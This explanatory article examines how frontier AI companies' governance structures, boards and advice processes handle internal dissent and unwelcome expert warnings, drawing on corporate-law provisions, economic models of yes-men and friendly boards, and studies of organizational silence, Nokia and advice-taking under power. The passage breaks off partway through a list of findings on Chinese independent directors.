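# How AI companies handle internal dissent and unwelcome expert advice

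## Who decides at an AI company, and how can disagreement reach them?

Internal dissent is disagreement with a company's decision or plan by an employee, executive or board member. Unwelcome expert advice comes from someone the company consulted for their expertise, and it goes against what the decision-maker wants to do. The two overlap. A finance chief who tells the chief executive that the company cannot afford a contract is dissenting, and is also giving the advice finance chiefs are hired to give.

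Most internal disagreements at AI companies would be familiar at any fast-growing firm. The stakes are higher at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies buy computing capacity years ahead, through contracts called compute commitments, and must pay even if their revenue falls short. Their products can also harm people who never bought them.

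Decision-makers *overrule* advice when they consider it and reject it. They *ignore* advice when they don't consider it, even if that's because it never reached them. The difference matters when judging a case afterwards. An overruled adviser got a hearing and may have been wrong, but when advice was ignored, nobody knows what the decision-makers would have done if they had considered it.

### Boards, officers and advisers

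Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of a board of directors. Shareholders elect the board, which meets a handful of times a year, approves the largest commitments, and hires the chief executive. Some directors may be executives of the company. An independent director is not an executive and has no significant business tie to the company.

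The chief executive runs the company between board meetings and proposes most of what the board votes on. The finance chief keeps the accounts, forecasts cash and works out what the company can afford. A board committee is a smaller group of directors, though the statute allows a committee of one. The board can give a committee nearly all its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws. The audit committee oversees the accounts and matters most for warnings about money. An advisory council is a group of outside experts who advise the company but cannot bind it. Management can usually close a council it set up.

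Shareholders can remove directors, and directors can remove executives. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors with or without cause, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The board can dismiss the chief executive. The statute leaves the removal of other officers to the bylaws and the board. In practice, the chief executive can often dismiss the finance chief, which is awkward because the finance chief's job includes warning the chief executive that the company will run out of money.

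A Delaware court blocked a majority shareholder's attempt to appoint officers directly, because Delaware law gives directors the power to run the company (*Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers*, 2015). An owner who wants a different chief executive has to change the board first.

### Proposing a plan and approving it

The standard account of why companies arrange themselves this way comes from the economists Fama and Jensen. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) divides any decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the results and setting rewards. The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen grouped those steps as decision *management*. They grouped ratifying and monitoring as decision *control*.

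Their hypothesis was that if the people who run an organization don't bear much of the financial result, the organization will survive only if different people handle management and control. At a large company the shareholders bear the result, since they get whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. A chief executive who commits $10 billion to a data center that nobody needs is mostly losing other people's money. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list what economists have feared from managers in that position: self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification. Excessive growth is the most relevant to compute commitments, and it doesn't require dishonesty, since an executive can sincerely believe in a plan that is too big.

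The weak point of the scheme is information. Fama and Jensen used the term *specific information* for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. In a complex organization, people at every level have some of it. An engineer knows that the new chips are arriving late, for example, and a salesperson knows which customer is about to leave. The directors who must ratify a contract know less about it than the people proposing it, and learn most of what they know from them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director has little legal reason to investigate a report that looks sound. If the chief executive decides what the board sees, ratification can become a formality, even though proposing and ratifying remain separate steps on paper.

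Fama and Jensen did see this problem. They described the board as a court of appeals for the managers below it, and argued that it must be able to draw on what colleagues know about one another. So they expected boards to seek lower-level managers' information about the people at the top, and pointed to the audit committee as a channel that connects directors with auditors and finance executives. They also expected several top managers to sit on the board, and the chief executive to be unable, in effect, to fire them without its consent. This protection from reprisals would allow them to keep informing the board. By the same reasoning, a finance chief who has no board seat and can be dismissed by the chief executive alone is a much less dependable source.

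This theory is about which arrangements survive competition, and it doesn't establish that any given board hears what it needs to hear. Fama and Jensen thought that a company where one executive really dominated both management and control would suffer in the market. That may take a long time if investors are eager to keep funding it.

### Founder control and public benefit corporations

Founder control is a founder's power to outvote the other shareholders or to choose the board, often through shares with extra votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9% of the shares to have a majority of the votes. Having more than one class of shares has become common among technology companies. Ritter (2026) found in *Initial Public Offerings* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 (48%)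 had more than one class, compared with 9.6% over the whole period since 1980. Anthropic has planned an unusual version for its own listing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

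Founder control fits poorly with Fama and Jensen's theory. They thought a board could safely rely on insiders because someone could always buy the shares of a badly run company and replace its managers. Nobody can buy control from a founder who won't sell. They also expected people who both manage and control a company to end up owning most of the financial claim on it, but a founder with extra votes can keep control while the public puts up much of the money. Yet investors in technology companies have not obviously suffered. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by an average of 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most sought-after companies are presumably the ones who can insist on extra votes, so the gap can't be credited to the votes themselves. Share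 returns also don't measure whether a company listened to the people inside it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also requires them to consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But directors owe no duty to those people or to the beneficiaries of the public purpose. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company must report on its public purpose to shareholders at least every two years, but need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require that. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company,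 $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% comes to $2 billion. Directors may therefore act on an employee's argument that the company is neglecting its purpose, but the employee cannot force them to.

### Warnings about money, strategy and harm

How a warning reaches decision-makers depends largely on its subject. Warnings about money, such as that a contract is unaffordable or a valuation is too high, start with finance staff, and companies already have channels for them through budgets, forecasts, auditors and the audit committee. These warnings can also be roughly tested by whether the company's cash lasts. At a listed company, the share price adds some outside pressure because it reflects how investors think the company's decisions will affect its future cash flows.

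Warnings about strategy concern whether a plan is wise or well timed, such as a plan to launch a product, acquire a company or go public on a certain date. No department is responsible for handling them. People tend to raise them in meetings with the chief executive, who has a lot invested in the plan and can fairly claim to know the business better than the objector. Events rarely settle the argument, because nobody sees how the other plan would have gone.

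Warnings about harm to others usually start with researchers, safety staff or outside experts. The people at risk may have no financial connection to the company, so the danger may not affect its budget or share price until it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. These warnings depend on the channels the company has chosen to set up, such as a safety committee or an advisory council. If those channels fail, the objector may go to a regulator or a journalist. The law forbids employers from retaliating for some of these reports, known as protected disclosures.

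Many objections fall into more than one category. A rushed release, for example, can be badly timed, expensive and dangerous. Someone who objects to it has some reason to lead with the expense, because objections about expense reach decision-makers more easily, and the danger can then drop out of the discussion.

### Leaving or speaking up

When a warning has no effect, people can leave or they can stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers, employees and citizens respond when an organization gets worse. Exit is straightforward, but the organization learns little from it about what went wrong. Voice conveys more detail, but it takes more effort and may not change anything.

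A credible threat to leave gives an objection weight. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and they are often the ones who would have objected most effectively. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their objections time to work. Hirschman didn't think loyalty always helped. His example was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house doubters, knew in advance what they would say, and could discount it.

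What people at an AI company gain or lose by quitting over a disagreement depends on their job. A well-known researcher can probably find work at a rival within weeks. A finance chief who quits shortly before a share sale alarms investors, so a threat to leave is powerful but hard to use more than once. A director who resigns in protest gives up their vote on the board.

### The route of one warning

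Suppose an AI developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue is about to sign a ten-year data-center contract at $6 billion a year, with payments starting in two years. The plan has revenue tripling by then, to $15 billion. Other costs will be $8 billion, so the company would have $1 billion a year to spare. An analyst in the finance department reruns the figures with revenue merely doubling. Now the company loses $4 billion a year, and the $6 billion it expects to have in the bank lasts eighteen months. She thinks doubling is about as likely as tripling. Her warning can stop at any of these points:

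1. The analyst may never send it. The contract is popular, she is new, and surely somebody senior has run the same numbers. Silence at this stage leaves no trace for anyone to find later.
2. Her manager has to cut forty pages to four. The table survives the cut, and her reasons for doubting the forecast, which take longer to explain, do not. Or the manager finds an error in her spreadsheet, in which case the warning *ought* to stop here. A board can't check every analyst's arithmetic, and part of the point of a hierarchy is that it doesn't have to.
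3. The finance chief reads the analysis and disagrees, having just spoken to lenders who seem willing to cover a shortfall. The finance chief has overruled the analyst. The directors, who will vote on the contract, have overruled nobody, because they don't know that the warning exists.
4. The chief executive negotiated the contract and wants it signed. If the finance chief does object, the chief executive can still decide that the board presentation will contain one forecast, the one with revenue tripling. The person proposing the plan is now editing the evidence against it, and the finance chief has to decide whether going around the boss is worth the job.
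5. Company rules normally set a size above which a contract needs the board's approval. If management splits the project into phases that each fall under the limit, the board may never vote on it.
6. The audit committee can question the finance chief without the chief executive in the room, which is probably the warning's best chance. But the committee's usual business is the accounts. Its members may see a contract that hasn't started yet as a matter of strategy and leave it for the full board.
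7. The full board sees both forecasts, argues about them and approves the contract. It has now overruled the analyst in the proper sense. She may also turn out to be wrong, since revenue might triple.
8. The board sees both forecasts and refuses, but a founder with a majority of the votes wants the data center. The founder can't sign the contract as a shareholder. The founder can replace the directors, if the company's charter allows it, and put the contract to the new ones.

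## Why is bad news softened on the way up and discounted at the top?

At most of the points where the analyst's warning could stop, nobody has to lie. People somewhat understate their concerns, and their superiors then somewhat discount what they are told, so the warning is weakened twice. Suppose a chief executive expects next year's revenue to be 100, and the finance chief's own work points to 60.

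### Getting paid to agree

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained how employees can come to agree with their boss even if the boss doesn't want flattery. For example, a company wants its finance chief to work hard on her revenue forecast, but the chief executive can't see how hard she works, and the actual figure won't be known for a year. He therefore compares her forecast with his own estimate. If both have worked carefully, their estimates should be close to the truth, and so close to each other. A wide gap makes him suspect that she was careless, so he ends up rewarding her for a forecast close to his own.

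This works well as long as she has no idea what he thinks, because then her best way to match a careful estimate is to make a careful one of her own. But she usually has some idea, since he talks about the plan in meetings, so she can earn the reward by shifting her estimate towards what she thinks he believes.

In an example with invented numbers, an employee's own work points to revenue of 60, and a remark by her boss suggests that he expects 100. Their estimates are about equally error-prone, the remark reflects his estimate with a similar amount of error, and neither of them has any other information. Her work is therefore a better guide to actual revenue than the remark, which contains the error in his estimate as well as its own. If she wanted the best forecast of revenue, she would put two-thirds of the weight on her own work and arrive at about 73. But her bonus depends on predicting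 his estimate, and the remark is the better guide to that, so she puts two-thirds of the weight on the remark and reports about 87.

He can't simply correct for this, even if he knows exactly how she shades her reports, because he doesn't know how clear a hint she got. If she had reported 60, his best estimate would have been 80, halfway between her figure and his own 100. When she reports 87, his best estimate is about 93. Her forecast has lost about two-thirds of its effect on him, even though neither of them is vain or cowardly.

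If a company stops rewarding agreement, workers also have less reason to do the work. In Prendergast's model, a company may still do best to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports. The model also predicts more centralized decisions than a company would otherwise choose. In a related paper, *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) studied supervisors who favor some of their workers. They argued that companies respond with flatter pay and bureaucratic rules for rewards, partly because checking on supervisors directly would also create yes-men.

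The incentive to conform should be weakest when advice can be checked quickly. A company can check a forecast of next quarter's sales within months and pay the forecaster according to its accuracy, but it can't check a forecast behind a ten-year data-center contract until the contract is well under way and the forecaster may have left. The model therefore suggests that advice about the longest commitments is the most likely to be softened, though it doesn't measure how much softening happens in real companies.

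An adviser can also slant advice without worrying about the boss's opinion of her. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants the same things he does, except that she gives no weight to what he would gain by turning all the projects down. If turning them all down is moderately attractive to him, she recommends a project that will look good over one that is better but harder to sell. For example, a head of infrastructure who wants *some* data center built may recommend the site with the famous partner because she expects the chief executive to reject the better site and build nothing. Both can end up worse off than if he had trusted her.

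### Saying nothing

In both of these models, the adviser at least sends a report. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) examines companies where people widely hold back what they know about problems. It treats this silence as a collective condition that employees create together as they make sense of how the company works, not just as a result of individual timidity. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the silence persists because employees believe that speaking up will bring trouble and that it won't change anything.

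The early evidence is suggestive but rather weak. NYU Stern cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. Almost anyone who has worked in an office for a few years could say the same, and the figure doesn't show how much the unspoken concerns mattered. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful. Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees of knowledge companies, most of whom had kept concerns from their supervisors. According to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, the third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. A company could promise never to punish anyone and still not hear from the people who believe this.

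Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs that keep employees from speaking up. They first interviewed people at a large corporation, who were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would plainly have helped the company, and then ran surveys and further studies. They found five beliefs that employees take for granted. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticize, and that they need solid data or a ready solution before they speak. They also think it is wrong to go over the boss's head or to embarrass the boss in front of others, and they expect speaking up to hurt their careers.

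The rule about solid data is especially hard to satisfy when the warning is financial. The analyst in the data-center example thinks revenue is as likely to double as to triple. Nobody, including the people who wrote the plan, has solid data on revenue two years from now, but she is the one expected to provide it because she is asking to change an existing plan.

Beliefs like these are also hard to correct, because someone who never speaks up never finds out what would have happened. Even so, some employees surely have their bosses exactly right. There is also little research on these beliefs. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a later paper on silence in teams, called Detert and Edmondson's work the only study of the subject, but Glassenberg's dissertation, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), had already tested the idea in three more studies.

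### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's share of world smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about a third in 2010, and it still had no real answer to the iPhone. To find out why, Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, conducted 76 interviews between late 2012 and early 2014 with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts.

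The people in charge saw the iPhone coming. Managers in strategy roles recalled having good specifications for it about a year before the launch. The chief executive forwarded a warning about touch screens with an order to act on it, and someone who worked closely with him remembered him raising the subject at every executive meeting. But top managers didn't have an accurate picture of what their own software teams could build, or by when.

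Middle managers had that picture and were afraid to share it. They described a chairman, formerly the chief executive, who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive who hit a table so hard that the fruit flew off it. One said that even as technical problems mounted, anyone who failed to keep up the pace top managers demanded would get a reputation as a loser. When another proposed criticizing a decision from above, his colleague replied that he had a family and small children. Middle managers were also afraid of each other, because a manager who exposed problems in another unit could expect to have his own unit's problems exposed at the next meeting.

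So they sent up good news. Vuori and Huy's informants described a demonstration staged to fake progress, usability tests whose bad results stayed hidden, and meetings where everyone waited for someone else to mention the problem first. One executive vice president believed that a touch phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule. Top managers made things worse by favoring people who promised more, and the top team had no software engineer who might have noticed that the promises were impossible.

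Bad news didn't flow downwards either. One top manager knew that Nokia's operating system, Symbian, had to be replaced, but he wouldn't admit it publicly because he feared it would hurt sales and thought the organization had to keep believing in Symbian until a replacement was ready. Many middle managers therefore weren't very worried about Apple. Several dismissed the iPhone as a bad phone because it lacked 3G. They were under pressure to hurry but didn't know how serious the problem was.

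A few Nokia managers were less afraid than the rest because they had enough money and standing of their own that the company's opinion of them mattered less. Most managers could not have found a comparable job without leaving Finland. This fits Hirschman's point about exit, that people with a good alternative are freer to object.

The interviews may be unreliable, because everyone interviewed knew how events had turned out, and former middle managers had reason to remember their bosses as frightening. To check the accounts, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events. They also found a 2007 newspaper article about fear at the company and private notes that two employees had written between 2005 and 2007. Of 23 informants who saw the finished explanation, 21 agreed with it. Vuori and Huy also sent a summary to 331 former managers and specifically invited disagreement.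 Only 37 (11%) replied, and all but three of them supported the findings.

There is good evidence that fear distorted the reports, but weaker evidence that the distortion made Nokia lose the market. Top managers chose to keep Nokia's own operating system because they hoped it would protect profits, while Samsung adopted Google's Android and prospered. With better information, they might have switched in time, or they might have kept the system and set more realistic deadlines. Nokia's board later set new rules for how it and the top managers talked to each other, according to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), a summary of the two researchers' later work.

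### Measuring how much advice counts

Now suppose that the finance chief doesn't shade anything. She tells the chief executive 60, he thinks it over, and the final plan has revenue of 92. Psychologists measure his response with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that he moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

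Here that is (92 − 100) ÷ (60 − 100), or −8 ÷ −40, which is 0.2. A weight of 0 means he kept his own number, 0.5 means he moved halfway to hers, and 1 means he adopted hers. If the adviser agrees with him, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be calculated. A weight of 0 also doesn't show whether the chief executive overruled her or ignored her.

With the same weight of 0.2, the softened report of 87 would have moved him only to about 97. If she had been frank and he had given her estimate the same weight as his own, the figure in the plan would be 80.

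In a typical experiment, people estimate some quantity, see another person's estimate, and may then revise their own. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, a habit now known as egocentric discounting. This can be reasonable, since some advisers deserve little weight. But the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that their research was one of the cases in which researchers could work out the right weight, and people still gave advice less than that.

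Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This puts people whose job is to warn about risks at a disadvantage, because even a finance chief who correctly says that a plan has a 50% chance of failing will look wrong half the time.

People may discount advice so much because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the reasons behind anyone else's, which is one explanation described in the paper *Seeking advice*. If so, the manager who cut the analyst's forty pages to four, keeping her table and dropping her arguments, removed the part most likely to persuade. Adding more advisers may also help less than one would hope. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) noted that people in earlier experiments gave the other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two,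 four or eight.

### What power adds

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether powerful people discount advice more. Its first study, the closest to office life, surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. It also asked an average of four coworkers per person how open that person was to advice. Coworkers rated people who reported more power over pay, hiring and decisions as somewhat less open to advice. The link was weak, and it reached statistical significance only after adjusting for sex, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they thought the person a good leader. The participants were 28 on average, so the result may not apply to people who run companies.

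Their experiments were a better test of cause. In one, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then spent two minutes writing about a time they had power over others, some about a time they lacked it, and a control group about what they had been eating. Then everyone saw another person's guesses, which were in fact the right answers to the nearest dollar. The powerful group gave this advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.26 for the control group and 0.28 for the powerless one. The powerful group was also more confident in its first guesses, although they were no more accurate, and this extra confidence explained part of the difference in weight.

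Because taking correct advice can only help, See and colleagues used real advice of mixed quality in their last experiment. They asked 126 students to estimate tuition at seven universities and showed them other students' answers. The powerful group gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the less powerful group. The powerful group's final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the less powerful group, a gap that chance could produce about one time in twelve. The difference was clearer when the researchers compared each group's error with what it would have been if students had always averaged their own estimates with the adviser's. The less powerful group did $498 worse than that, and the powerful group did $1,542 worse.

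*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects. In the first experiment, with 107 students, those who had written about having power ignored advice completely on 66% of their judgments, against 34% in the control group. In the second, 132 students guessed at jars of coins, and the average weight they gave to advice was 0.14 for the powerful and 0.63 for the powerless. Powerful students ignored even practiced advisers on about 76% of judgments, compared with 9% for powerless students. Tost and colleagues attributed this to powerful people seeing experts as rivals. In the final experiment, getting powerful people to feel cooperative towards their advisers made them give more weight to experts than to novices.

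That would be an important finding for any company with expert advisers, but Harvard concluded that the paper's second author, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her collaborators then set up Many Co-Authors, a website where they state who handled the data in their joint work. It lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments. Nobody has vetted the collaborators' answers, and the listing is not an accusation against this paper.

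The reported effects also differ enough to warrant caution. Both teams had people write about power and then guess at jars of coins. See and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 between the powerful and the powerless, while Tost and colleagues found a gap of 0.49. The setups differed in other ways, but it's hard to see why that would produce a fivefold difference. The smaller number is safer to rely on. On that evidence, feeling powerful modestly worsens the common habit of discounting advice. The claim that powerful people disregard experts in particular still needs confirmation from data that Gino didn't handle.

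### Chief executives themselves

In *Getting By with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003), McDonald and Westphal combined surveys of chief executives with company records. When results were poor, chief executives sought more advice from executives at other companies who were their friends or resembled them, and less from acquaintances and people unlike them. Companies whose chief executives did this were less likely to change strategy. The friends may have reassured them. Or chief executives who had already decided not to change strategy may have sought out people who would agree, in which case the advice changed nothing.

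Flattery seems to work in a similar way. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed chief executives and the people around them about compliments and voiced agreement with the chief executive's opinions. Chief executives who received more of both rated their own strategic judgment more highly and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Subordinates who agree for the sake of a bonus make the boss more confident, and See and colleagues found that confident people take less advice, so the boss is more likely to discount the next honest report.

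It is difficult to show that a chief executive *should* have changed strategy, because there is no right answer to check the decision against. In *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again* (2015), Chen, Crossland and Luo avoided this problem by studying companies' forecasts of their own earnings, which can be compared with the actual results. Companies with overconfident chief executives improved their forecasts less after errors. Nobody had softened the actual earnings figures, and nobody could dismiss them as a colleague's pessimism, so softened reports can't fully explain why leaders fail to act on bad news.

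### When a low weight is the right one

The chief executive who gave the finance chief a weight of 0.2 may still have been right. If two people's errors are independent and neither person is biased in a known direction, the best weight depends only on how accurate each of them usually is. Two equally accurate forecasters should get equal weight, and a weight of 0.2 is right if the finance chief's typical error is twice the size of the chief executive's. That might be true of a founder who talks to customers every day and a finance chief who joined last month. It's a strong claim about an experienced finance chief's judgment of cash, and most chief executives who discount their finance chief's advice have presumably never thought of it in those terms.

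The adviser may also have a known bias. Finance chiefs get blamed when a company runs out of money, but seldom when it grows more slowly than it could have. If their forecasts have come in 10% low for five years, the chief executive is right to add the 10% back. By the same reasoning, if he has reason to think that people soften what they tell him, he should treat a mildly worrying report as a very worrying one.

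Wariness of advice can be reasonable outside the laboratory. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring to experiments a caution that serves them well elsewhere, where trusting too much can do serious harm. A stranger guessing about a jar of coins in an experiment has no agenda, whereas someone advising a chief executive often has a budget to defend.

The experiments differ from corporate strategy in other important ways. The participants felt powerful because of a short writing exercise, not because of any skill. Real chief executives have usually gained power partly by being right about something, so some of their confidence may be deserved. But the students had no pride at stake and had told nobody their first guess, while a chief executive has often announced the plan to investors before the finance chief finishes her analysis. See and colleagues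 suggested that publicly committing to an initial answer might make powerful people discount advice even more. They also thought the effect might disappear if the advice came before the powerful person had formed an opinion, but they didn't test either idea.

Perhaps the largest difference is that students in these experiments could move part of the way toward the advice, while many company decisions are yes or no. Suppose the company forecasts revenue of 100, the finance chief forecasts 60, and the data-center contract makes sense only if revenue is above 85. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives 80, and the company would turn the contract down. Giving hers a weight of 0.2 gives 92, and the company signs, as it would have if she had said nothing.

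## When do boards challenge a chief executive, and does it help?

The board could still refuse that contract if it learned about the finance chief's forecast of 60. Filling the board with independent directors who question the chief executive hard may not bring the forecast to light, because most of what directors know about the company comes from him, and he can respond to harder questioning by telling them less.

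### Why a tougher board may know less

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, turned this worry into a model in which the board has two jobs. It advises the chief executive, which he likes, because advice improves his decision and leaves it in his hands. It also monitors him, which here means that it sometimes takes the decision away and imposes its own choice. He dislikes that, partly because he prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and partly because he values being in charge. Events run in this order:

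1. Shareholders elect a board. The more independent its directors are, the less it costs them to cross the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth looking at. Sometimes the directors learn it too. Otherwise he decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors have time to investigate only one group. If they know the right one, they find out which project in it is best. If they don't, they learn nothing useful.
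4. The board decides how hard to monitor. With some probability it wins control and picks the project. If not, he picks, after hearing its advice.

The probability that the board takes over depends on what it knows:

informed board: *I* × (*v* + *g*²)

uninformed board: *I* × *g*²

Here *I* is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, *g* is the distance between the chief executive's favorite project and the shareholders' best one, and *v* is the uncertainty he would still face after hearing an informed board's advice. An uninformed board that takes over can only remove his bias, while an informed board can also remove the remaining uncertainty, so it has more reason to step in. The chief executive gets better advice by talking to the directors, but he also raises his chance of losing the decision by *I* × *v*, which is larger for a more independent board.

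Suppose, with invented numbers, that control is worth 100 to a chief executive and good advice is worth 10. A lenient board would override him 2% of the time if uninformed and 7% if informed. Talking to it raises his risk of losing control by five percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so he talks. A board three times as independent would override him 6% of the time if uninformed and 21% if informed. Talking now carries an expected loss of 15, so he keeps quiet. The tough board therefore overrides him slightly less often than the lenient one does, and without the information he would have given it. A board twice as independent as the lenient one is the toughest he would still talk to. Shareholders would do best with that board, unless directors can often find things out without him.

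If the chief executive doesn't much mind losing control, shareholders can elect a fully independent board and he will still share information with it. The more he minds, the friendlier the board must be for him to share. Past some point, the harm from a friendlier board outweighs the value of his information, and shareholders do better with a fully independent board that he tells nothing. But if directors learn almost nothing except through him, a board he tells nothing is never the best choice.

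In the model, directors can't punish a chief executive for withholding information, since they may not know what to ask for. That seems too pessimistic about a ten-year contract, where any director can ask what happens if revenue only doubles. Adams and Ferreira also admit it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. They suggest having different people advise and monitor the chief executive. Some European countries have separate management and supervisory boards, and an American audit committee does some of the work of a supervisory board. Separating the roles helps only if what he tells his advisers doesn't reach the people who monitor him.

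### Bosses who need willing subordinates

Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out the chief executive's subordinates. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar examined how subordinates constrain a chief executive. In their model, he has private information about which of two projects is better, and he orders a subordinate to carry one out. She can't refuse, but she works harder on a project she likes.

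Suppose a chief executive has talked about project A for years, and doing it is worth 20 to him whether or not it succeeds. Success with either project is worth another 100. Based on his latest information, A would have a 45% chance of success with full effort, and B would have a 55% chance. If his deputy likes A as much as he does, A is worth 65 to him and B is worth 55, so he picks the project less likely to succeed. A deputy who prefers B would put less effort into A, and its chance of success would drop to 30%. A would then be worth only 50 to him, so he would pick B even though no one had argued with him.

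His orders also become more credible. The deputy knows that he wouldn't order A on weak evidence, so when he does order it she works harder than she would for a boss who always chose A. She still won't work as hard as an enthusiast would. If A had an 80% chance of success, her doubts might bring it down to 65%. According to the three economists, the better decisions outweigh the lost effort when the chief executive's private information matters a lot.

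A deputy's independence improves decisions in this model, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model a board's independence can make it useless. A board can take a decision away from the chief executive, and he can make that less likely by withholding information. A deputy can only work less hard, and hiding the case for his plan would be unlikely to make her more enthusiastic about it.

### Who was there before the boss?

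To test the idea, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counted top executives as independent if they had joined the company before the current chief executive took the job, which outsiders could check. They reasoned that a chief executive hires people who share his views or owe him a favor. Using data on the best-paid executives at large American companies from 1992 to 2002, they calculated the share who had arrived after him. That share grows automatically the longer he stays, and chief executives from outside often bring their own teams, so the researchers estimated the share to expect from such facts and used the difference between the actual and expected shares.

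Companies with more dependent executives did worse. When dependence was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, return on assets was about one percentage point lower the next year. The gap was larger after acquisitions worth more than $300 million. Four years after these deals, shareholders of acquirers with more independent executives had lost about 15%, adjusted for market movements, while shareholders of the others had lost almost 30%. Both groups bought other companies about equally often and spent similar amounts relative to their size, so the difference must lie in what they bought, what they paid, or how they ran it afterwards.

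The published version, by Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), reached the same conclusions. strategy+business' *The Power of "Independent" Senior Executives* gives its figures, from data running to 2009, as a fall of 0.5 to 0.8 points in return on assets and acquisition losses of 45% against 16%. The magazine attributes the fall in returns to "even the smallest uptick" in dependence, which can't be right. The figure is presumably for an increase of one standard deviation, as in the draft. The estimated cost of a bad acquisition evidently depends heavily on the years and methods used, but the direction of the effect was the same.

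Shareholder-friendly company charters, by contrast, made no clear difference to how acquisitions turned out. The 2005 draft also found that companies with more employees on the board tended to have more independent executives. This would surprise most governance reformers, but it fits Fama and Jensen's view that several top managers should sit on the board to keep it informed.

The measure is crude because it is based on hiring dates, which don't show whether anyone disagreed. In more than a third of the yearly company records, it depends on one executive's hiring date. Landier and colleagues conceded that they had no "smoking gun" on causation, but they found that the executive team usually changed before profits did. This counts against the simplest alternative, that falling profits lead to a purge. Executives may see trouble coming and leave early, but Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2006)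 reported in a later draft that such departures didn't explain the results. They were less able to rule out that domineering chief executives both replace their colleagues and make bad acquisitions, with neither causing the other. They pointed out that their measure was only weakly related to whether the chief executive also chaired the board, but many domineering chief executives don't hold both roles.

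### What directors do in meetings

Researchers rarely get to see what happens in a boardroom. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to NBER's 2012 summary, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*. That summary gives the number of companies as nine.

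The boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, and management gave them only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or didn't vote with the chief executive. Judging by these minutes, directors with doubts are much more likely to ask for more information than to vote no.

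China offers a much larger sample, because since 2004 its listed companies have had to disclose how independent directors vote and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and in most cases only one director dissented. Almost a third of the disputed proposals concerned investments, acquisitions or restructuring, and another sixth were deals with insiders or affiliated companies.

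To learn who dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors voting on the same proposal. They found that:

- Younger directors dissented more, as did those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards. Age made a clear difference only among directors who already had a reputation.
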